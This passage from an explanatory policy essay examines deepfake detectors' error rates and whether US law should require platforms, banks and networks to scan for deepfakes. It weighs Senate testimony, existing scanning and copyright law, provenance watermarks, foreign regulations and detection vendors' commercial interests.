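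Banks have many such signals, including the device, the account history and the payment itself. Platforms have fewer, and theirs can mislead. A bystander who opens an account to post genuine footage of an explosion has no posting history, so the account would look suspicious as well. The reply also doesn't help a person whose video a platform removes based on the score alone.

### Which uses tolerate which errors

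In *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results* (2026), Ahmed, Resemble AI's chief executive, advises banks that screen for fraud to minimise missed fakes, and advises platforms that remove content automatically to minimise false positives. Ahmed competes with Colman, but his advice is sound because the two mistakes have very different consequences.

A bank can tolerate the most false positives, provided a flag only delays a payment until someone calls the customer back on a known number. Suppose 100 of 100,000 callers requesting large transfers are fakes. A detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine callers would stop 95 fakes and trigger about 5,000 unnecessary callbacks, which is reasonable for large transfers. At the 53.7% false-positive rate that Podonos measured, the bank would call back more than half of its genuine customers, so using the detector would have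 little advantage over calling everyone. If a flag froze the account instead, even a 5% false-positive rate would be too high.

Enough human reviewers can also catch some false positives. At two minutes per item, the 59,000 flags in the table's first row would take nearly 2,000 hours to check, compared with about 350 hours for those in the second row. Professional investigators judged images better than any of six freely available tools in blinded tests by Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, reported in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (2026). But careful analysis is slow, and Farid says that on social media the contest is over "within 20 minutes", according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). A platform could limit a flagged post's reach while somebody checks it, which would do less harm than deleting the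 post if it turned out to be genuine.

Even warnings, which Colman calls the bare minimum, need a very low false positive rate. If only 16% were right, most would cast doubt on genuine posts, and users would learn to ignore them. If 1% of posts are fake, the false positive rate has to be near 0.1% for about nine in ten warnings to be right. The best speech detectors have reached that rate on clean clips, but BitMind's video detector caught only a quarter of real-world fakes at a false positive rate of about 1%.

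Automatic removal requires the lowest error rate of all, because it silences the person who posted and leaves viewers nothing to judge. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, a platform would delete 990 genuine items from every million uploads in the second row. A detector's score can justify sending a post to a reviewer, but the measured error rates are too high for a platform to remove posts on the score alone.

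## Should institutions carry the duty, and who gains if they do?

Colman argues mostly by analogy that platforms should have to scan uploads for deepfakes, since the law already makes them scan for other material. Rijul Gupta, chief executive of the detection company Deep Media, gave the Senate hearing a more direct reason. In Iyer's transcript, he calls deepfakes a market failure and their harm a negative externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. A platform can profit from the attention a fake attracts while the people deceived bear the loss. This is a good reason to make platforms bear some of the cost, but a weaker reason to require them to use detectors, because a company that had to pay for the harm could choose its own way of reducing it.

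### What platforms already have to do

Colman told the senators that YouTube checks uploads for underage imagery and copyrighted songs "because of regulations". He then asked for rules that would bind platforms "the same way they're required to scan for underage imagery", though US federal law does not require them to scan for it.

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a company that learns of apparent child abuse imagery on its service must report it to a national clearinghouse. The same section does not require companies to monitor their users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for it. Congress has since raised the fines for knowingly failing to report, but companies still have no duty to search. The fines now reach $850,000 for a first offence by the largest services and $1 million for a repeat offence, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*.

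Copyright law doesn't require scanning either. Section 512 of U.S. copyright law protects a platform from damages over its users' uploads if, among other conditions, it promptly removes infringing files once it learns of them. The platform doesn't have to monitor its service to qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* explains that courts have left monitoring to copyright holders. YouTube therefore checks for songs by choice, though the risk of lawsuits gives it a reason to. The Take It Down Act of 2025 takes a similar approach to intimate images, including deepfakes, by giving platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request.

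Colman's comparison shows that platforms can run checks at upload, but it offers no precedent for forcing them to. Congress did not require platforms to scan even for abuse imagery that is a crime to possess. *Internet.gov*, a law review article, argues that technology companies do little to combat this imagery proactively because the law requires so little of them. This contradicts Colman's account of the law, but it may help his case for creating a duty.

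A scanning duty would also carry a constitutional risk, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022) sets out. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies acting on their own, so several appeals courts have accepted evidence from voluntary scans. If a law compelled the scans, or pushed companies hard enough towards them, a court might treat the companies as government agents and exclude what they found from a criminal trial. For deepfakes, the risk would depend on what the law covered, because people can expect privacy in the messages they send privately but hardly in videos they post publicly.

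### Known files and new ones

Platforms usually check for abuse imagery by comparing uploads with pictures that a person has already examined and judged illegal. For each known picture, a list stores a hash value, which software computes from the picture and which identifies it like a fingerprint. When a user uploads a file, the platform computes the file's hash and looks for it on the list. A match means the upload is almost certainly a copy of a known picture.

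Judges disagree about how much a match establishes. According to the Congressional Research Service, three appeals courts have let police open matched files without a warrant, partly because someone had previously viewed identical ones. The Ninth Circuit refused in 2021, stressing that nobody at Google had looked at the attachments. A detector's score for a new video is weaker evidence than a match, because nobody has examined the video or a copy of it.

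Abuse imagery is also illegal no matter who posts it, whereas the same deepfake of a politician may be fraud in one post and satire in another. Songs fall in between, because a match identifies the recording but doesn't show whether the uploader had permission to use it.

Colman's comparison works much better for copies of known fakes. Once a reviewer had confirmed that the Pentagon picture was fake, a platform could have hashed it and caught later uploads with very few false positives, though an edited copy can escape an exact match. Gupta included a database for this purpose in his proposals to the senators. Matching would not have stopped the first post, but Colman's complaint was about the millions of shares that followed. A duty to act on confirmed fakes is easier to justify than a duty to judge every new upload. A label would often be better than removal, because news reports that debunk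 a picture have to show it.

### Other answers at the hearing

Zohaib Ahmed, who had put his company's detector online for free, did not think consumers should have to check files forever. He compared 2024 with the web of 1998, when malware was already spreading but browsers did not yet show red warning screens. He disagrees with Colman about what people should do until platforms act. Colman also overlooks that people using a consumer tool submit files they already suspect. Fakes are more common among those files than among all uploads, so a larger share of the tool's flags will be right. The tool doesn't help people who suspect nothing, or who are on the phone with a fraudster.

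Gupta wanted several layers of protection, including hidden watermarks, a hash database and detectors, with duties on the makers of AI generators as well as on platforms. He compared the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, since each has holes that another may cover. Encryption leaves one such hole, because fake nude pictures of classmates often circulate on services such as WhatsApp, where only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message and the company cannot scan it. Gupta proposed "AI poisoning" instead, which alters a photograph when its owner posts it so that software for making fake nudes produces garbage.

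A phone could scan messages before encrypting them or after decrypting them. Apple planned a similar scan for abuse imagery in photos being uploaded to iCloud, but delayed it after privacy advocates objected and later dropped it. Scanning private messages for deepfakes would be even harder to defend, because most deepfakes are legal.

David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, stressed voter education. Investigators estimated that the fake Biden call had reached between 5,000 and 25,000 voters, and officials used the press attention to tell people to ignore it and vote. Turnout broke a record, though Scanlan agreed that nobody can know what effect the call had. But reporters were already watching the presidential primary, and Senator Blumenthal pointed out that a fake in a city council race might get no such coverage. Scanlan did not offer education as a complete answer, and he admitted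 that he did not know how to deal with very realistic fakes in real time.

Some still argue for educating users. In July 2026 the lawyer Matthew Ferraro told the Senate's committee on aging that the surest defence "lies between our ears", supported by detectors and provenance. Some of the advice in *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (2026), such as looking for mismatched earrings or listening for odd intonation, relies on people spotting fakes by eye or ear, which they do badly in experiments. His advice to agree on a secret phrase or ring an agency's official number doesn't require that skill.

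Consumer Reports would place more of the duty on the companies whose tools are used to make the fakes. It examined six cheap or free voice-cloning services and found that many lacked basic precautions, such as making users read out a statement of consent. Requiring such precautions would make fraud harder without anyone having to scan calls, though it would not stop a forger who runs open-source software.

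### Provenance as an alternative

Colman objects that malicious users will not attach provenance, and he told the senators that a wrong watermark gives a false sense of security. In his undated essay *The Inadequacy of Deepfake Watermarking*, he adds that labels leave users to interpret the context for themselves, which many lack the skills to do. The essay ends by recommending his own company's product: "We are that solution."

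In his outlook for 2026, Colman is more positive about SynthID, a watermark that Google's models build into their output. He writes that the methods that defeated earlier watermarks do not work on it, and he recommends combining such tools with detectors in the Swiss cheese approach Gupta described. This change is smaller than it seems, because a forger who uses Google's generator can't choose whether to attach SynthID, which makes the objection about bad actors much weaker. The objection still applies to anyone who chooses a generator without a watermark.

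A watermark can identify some fakes with much more certainty than a detector can, but removing those fakes makes the detector's remaining flags less reliable, because fakes are then rarer among the files it checks. In the earlier example, 10,000 of a million uploads are fake, and the detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine files. If watermarks identify half the fakes first, the share of the detector's remaining flags that are correct falls from 16% to about 9%.

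The commenter on bpcrd's Hacker News thread who feared false positives wanted to rely on provenance instead of detection. Websites would sign the files they publish, and browsers would warn about unsigned ones. The commenter accepted that this would miss more fakes. The warnings could also mislead, since a bystander's genuine video may be unsigned.

### How laws have divided the duty

California's AB 2655, passed in 2024, came close to what Colman asked of Congress. It required large platforms to remove certain deceptive election fakes in the months around a vote and to label others. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Congress could amend Section 230, so the ruling is a bigger obstacle for states than for the federal law Colman wants. But the First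 Amendment also binds Congress, and Mendez struck down a companion California law on free speech grounds the same month.

Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, gives the first task to AI makers. Large providers must offer a free public tool that checks whether their own system made a file. Legislators postponed the law's start to August 2026, and from 2027 large platforms must also show users the provenance data attached to uploads. The law leaves individuals to decide what to check, which Colman opposes. Someone with a suspicious clip might also have to try one company's tool after another.

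China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, put the duty on platforms. A platform must first look for provenance data in an uploaded file. If it finds none, it relies on the user's declaration. If the user declares nothing but the platform detects signs of AI, it must label the file as suspected AI content. Platforms therefore rely on the kind of detection Colman sells only after trying the two methods he criticises. The resulting label is a warning, which Colman calls the "bare minimum". He told the senators that China was ahead of the United States in regulating deepfakes and that foreign rules were "absolutely" applicable. Gupta cautioned them against China's state-driven approach, which he said seriously harms the public.

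For fraud, Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act of 2025 is closer to Colman's idea of shared institutional duty. It requires banks, phone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams once the government designates their sectors. It doesn't require them to use deepfake detectors. A bank could meet part of its duty by delaying suspicious payments, and a phone company by blocking numbers that scammers use.

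The United States has no equivalent. Ferraro told senators that regulators rely on existing fraud law because no national law addresses deepfake scams. The Treasury's financial crimes unit has alerted banks to deepfake fraud, but an alert does not oblige them to scan calls. Shapanka writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there are also no federal rules on AI in elections.

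Gupta told the hearing he believed Reality Defender worked closely with telecoms companies, though Colman has not specified a duty for phone networks. The distinction between banks and networks matters for privacy because a bank that scans calls to its own call centre is a party to the conversation, while a network that scanned a call between a grandmother and her grandson would be a third party listening in.

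### Free speech

Carl Szabo is general counsel of NetChoice, a trade association of online companies. In *Testimony of Carl Szabo* (2024), he told a House subcommittee that existing laws on fraud, defamation and elections already cover most malicious deepfakes, and that broad new laws would also apply to legitimate speech. His best example is an Iowa bill that would have required a disclaimer on political material made with AI. Its definition was so broad that automatic cropping or colour correction could have made the disclaimer mandatory, and leaving it off could have led to up to 90 days in jail.

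Szabo's main case study is weaker. He describes the fake Biden call as announcing the president's withdrawal from the race, and cites a New Hampshire law against false reports of withdrawal. But in the recording played to the Senate, the voice tells Democrats to save their vote for November. Laws against voter suppression may well cover the call, but investigators could apply them only after voters had heard it. Colman is mainly concerned with protecting listeners, which is a different task from punishing the caller.

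Two senators preferred liability to a scanning rule. Josh Hawley said that Instagram would adopt "all kinds of new technology" if it feared a billion-dollar verdict, and Mazie Hirono suggested moving towards ending Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) criticises a step in that direction in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In August 2026 an appeals panel held that Meta could not immediately appeal when a lower court denied it Section 230 protection, which makes it harder to end lawsuits over user speech early. If platforms faced years in court over every fake they missed but no legal risk for deleting genuine posts, they would have a reason to delete anything that looked doubtful.

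### Who gains

Colman was open at the hearing about his company's interest in a mandate. He said the technology already existed but that regulations were needed to get platforms "to use us".

Several of Reality Defender's investors could gain twice, from their shares and from reselling its technology. Umesh (2026) reports in *KPMG LLP acquires stake in deepfake detection business Reality Defender* that KPMG, which invested on undisclosed terms, plans to add deepfake detection to its cyber and fraud prevention work. Accenture is also building the product into its services, Biometric Update reported when Accenture joined a funding round that had grown to $33 million. The venture arms of IBM and Booz Allen joined the same round. BNY, a bank, has also invested, as Colman announced in *Reality Defender Secures Strategic Investments from BNY, Samsung Next, and Fusion Fund*. Competitors would also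 benefit from a mandate. Singal (2026), in *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B*, reports a $25 million investment in another company, Modulate, and a forecast of nearly 5.5 billion voice detection checks a year by 2028.

The charge of self-interest against Colman follows from his company's position, not from anything the critics wrote. Szabo objects to broad laws without mentioning Colman. The Hacker News commenters attacked Colman's product, and one called it "irresponsible and dangerous", but they did not question his motives for wanting regulation.

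Colman's financial interest in detection doesn't make his argument false. Most of the evidence that people score poorly on unfamiliar voices comes from researchers with no stake in his company. His interest matters more for claims where he is the public's only source, such as his accuracy figures and the hundred-billion-dollar crash. It may also influence which remedy he prefers. At the hearing, Colman recommended detection that needs no watermark, while Ahmed, whose company makes watermarks, recommended watermarking all election audio. Szabo's testimony needs the same scrutiny because he speaks for companies that would have to pay for the scanning.

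### The free tier

In *Deepfake Detection Starts at the Top*, an undated post on Reality Defender's website, Steinhardt wrote that the company did not believe consumer-level detection services should exist. He gave the same reason as Colman, a concern for fairness. In August 2025 the company opened its detector to any developer, free up to a monthly limit.

Colman explained the change to DCVC, one of his investors, in the interview *Reality Defender democratizes deepfake detection with public API launch*. He said each success with a large client had raised the question "What about everyone else?" Small companies face the same fakes with smaller budgets. He wanted detection built into every app and invisible to its users.

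For developers, this is an expansion rather than a reversal, because a dating app that scans its profiles spares its users the job, just as a bank does. But the launch post by bpcrd also made offers to individuals, inviting readers to email up to 50 files for scanning, with "no setup required", and to add the detector to their own Zoom calls. The company was already answering emails from worried members of the public when Steinhardt wrote, so it never followed its principle strictly. Its practice no longer matches the statement that such services should not exist, although Colman can still consistently say that nobody should have to use them.

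### Rules that favour no product

Lawmakers could accept much of Colman's argument without relying on his claims about the product. They could set maximum error rates and have an independent body test detectors on files the makers have never seen, at the settings customers will use. Ahmed proposed a certification programme for watermarks, and a similar one would suit detectors. Platforms should also be free to build their own detectors or meet the standard in another way. Reality Defender would have to compete under such a rule, and its rivals did better on the speech test described earlier.

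Copyright law contains a model for this. Section 512 requires platforms to accommodate "standard technical measures" for protecting works, but only if those measures come out of an open process, are available to anyone on reasonable terms and do not impose substantial costs. But the International Center for Law & Economics found in a white paper that no such measures had emerged in nearly 25 years. A deepfake law that relied on the industry to agree on a standard might wait as long, so a regulator would need the power to set one.

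The same section gives users a way to contest a removal, which a deepfake law would also need. The platform must tell the user what it has taken down and, if the user objects, restore it within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner goes to court. That may be fast enough for a song, but a bystander whose genuine video of an explosion was flagged as fake would need an answer within hours.
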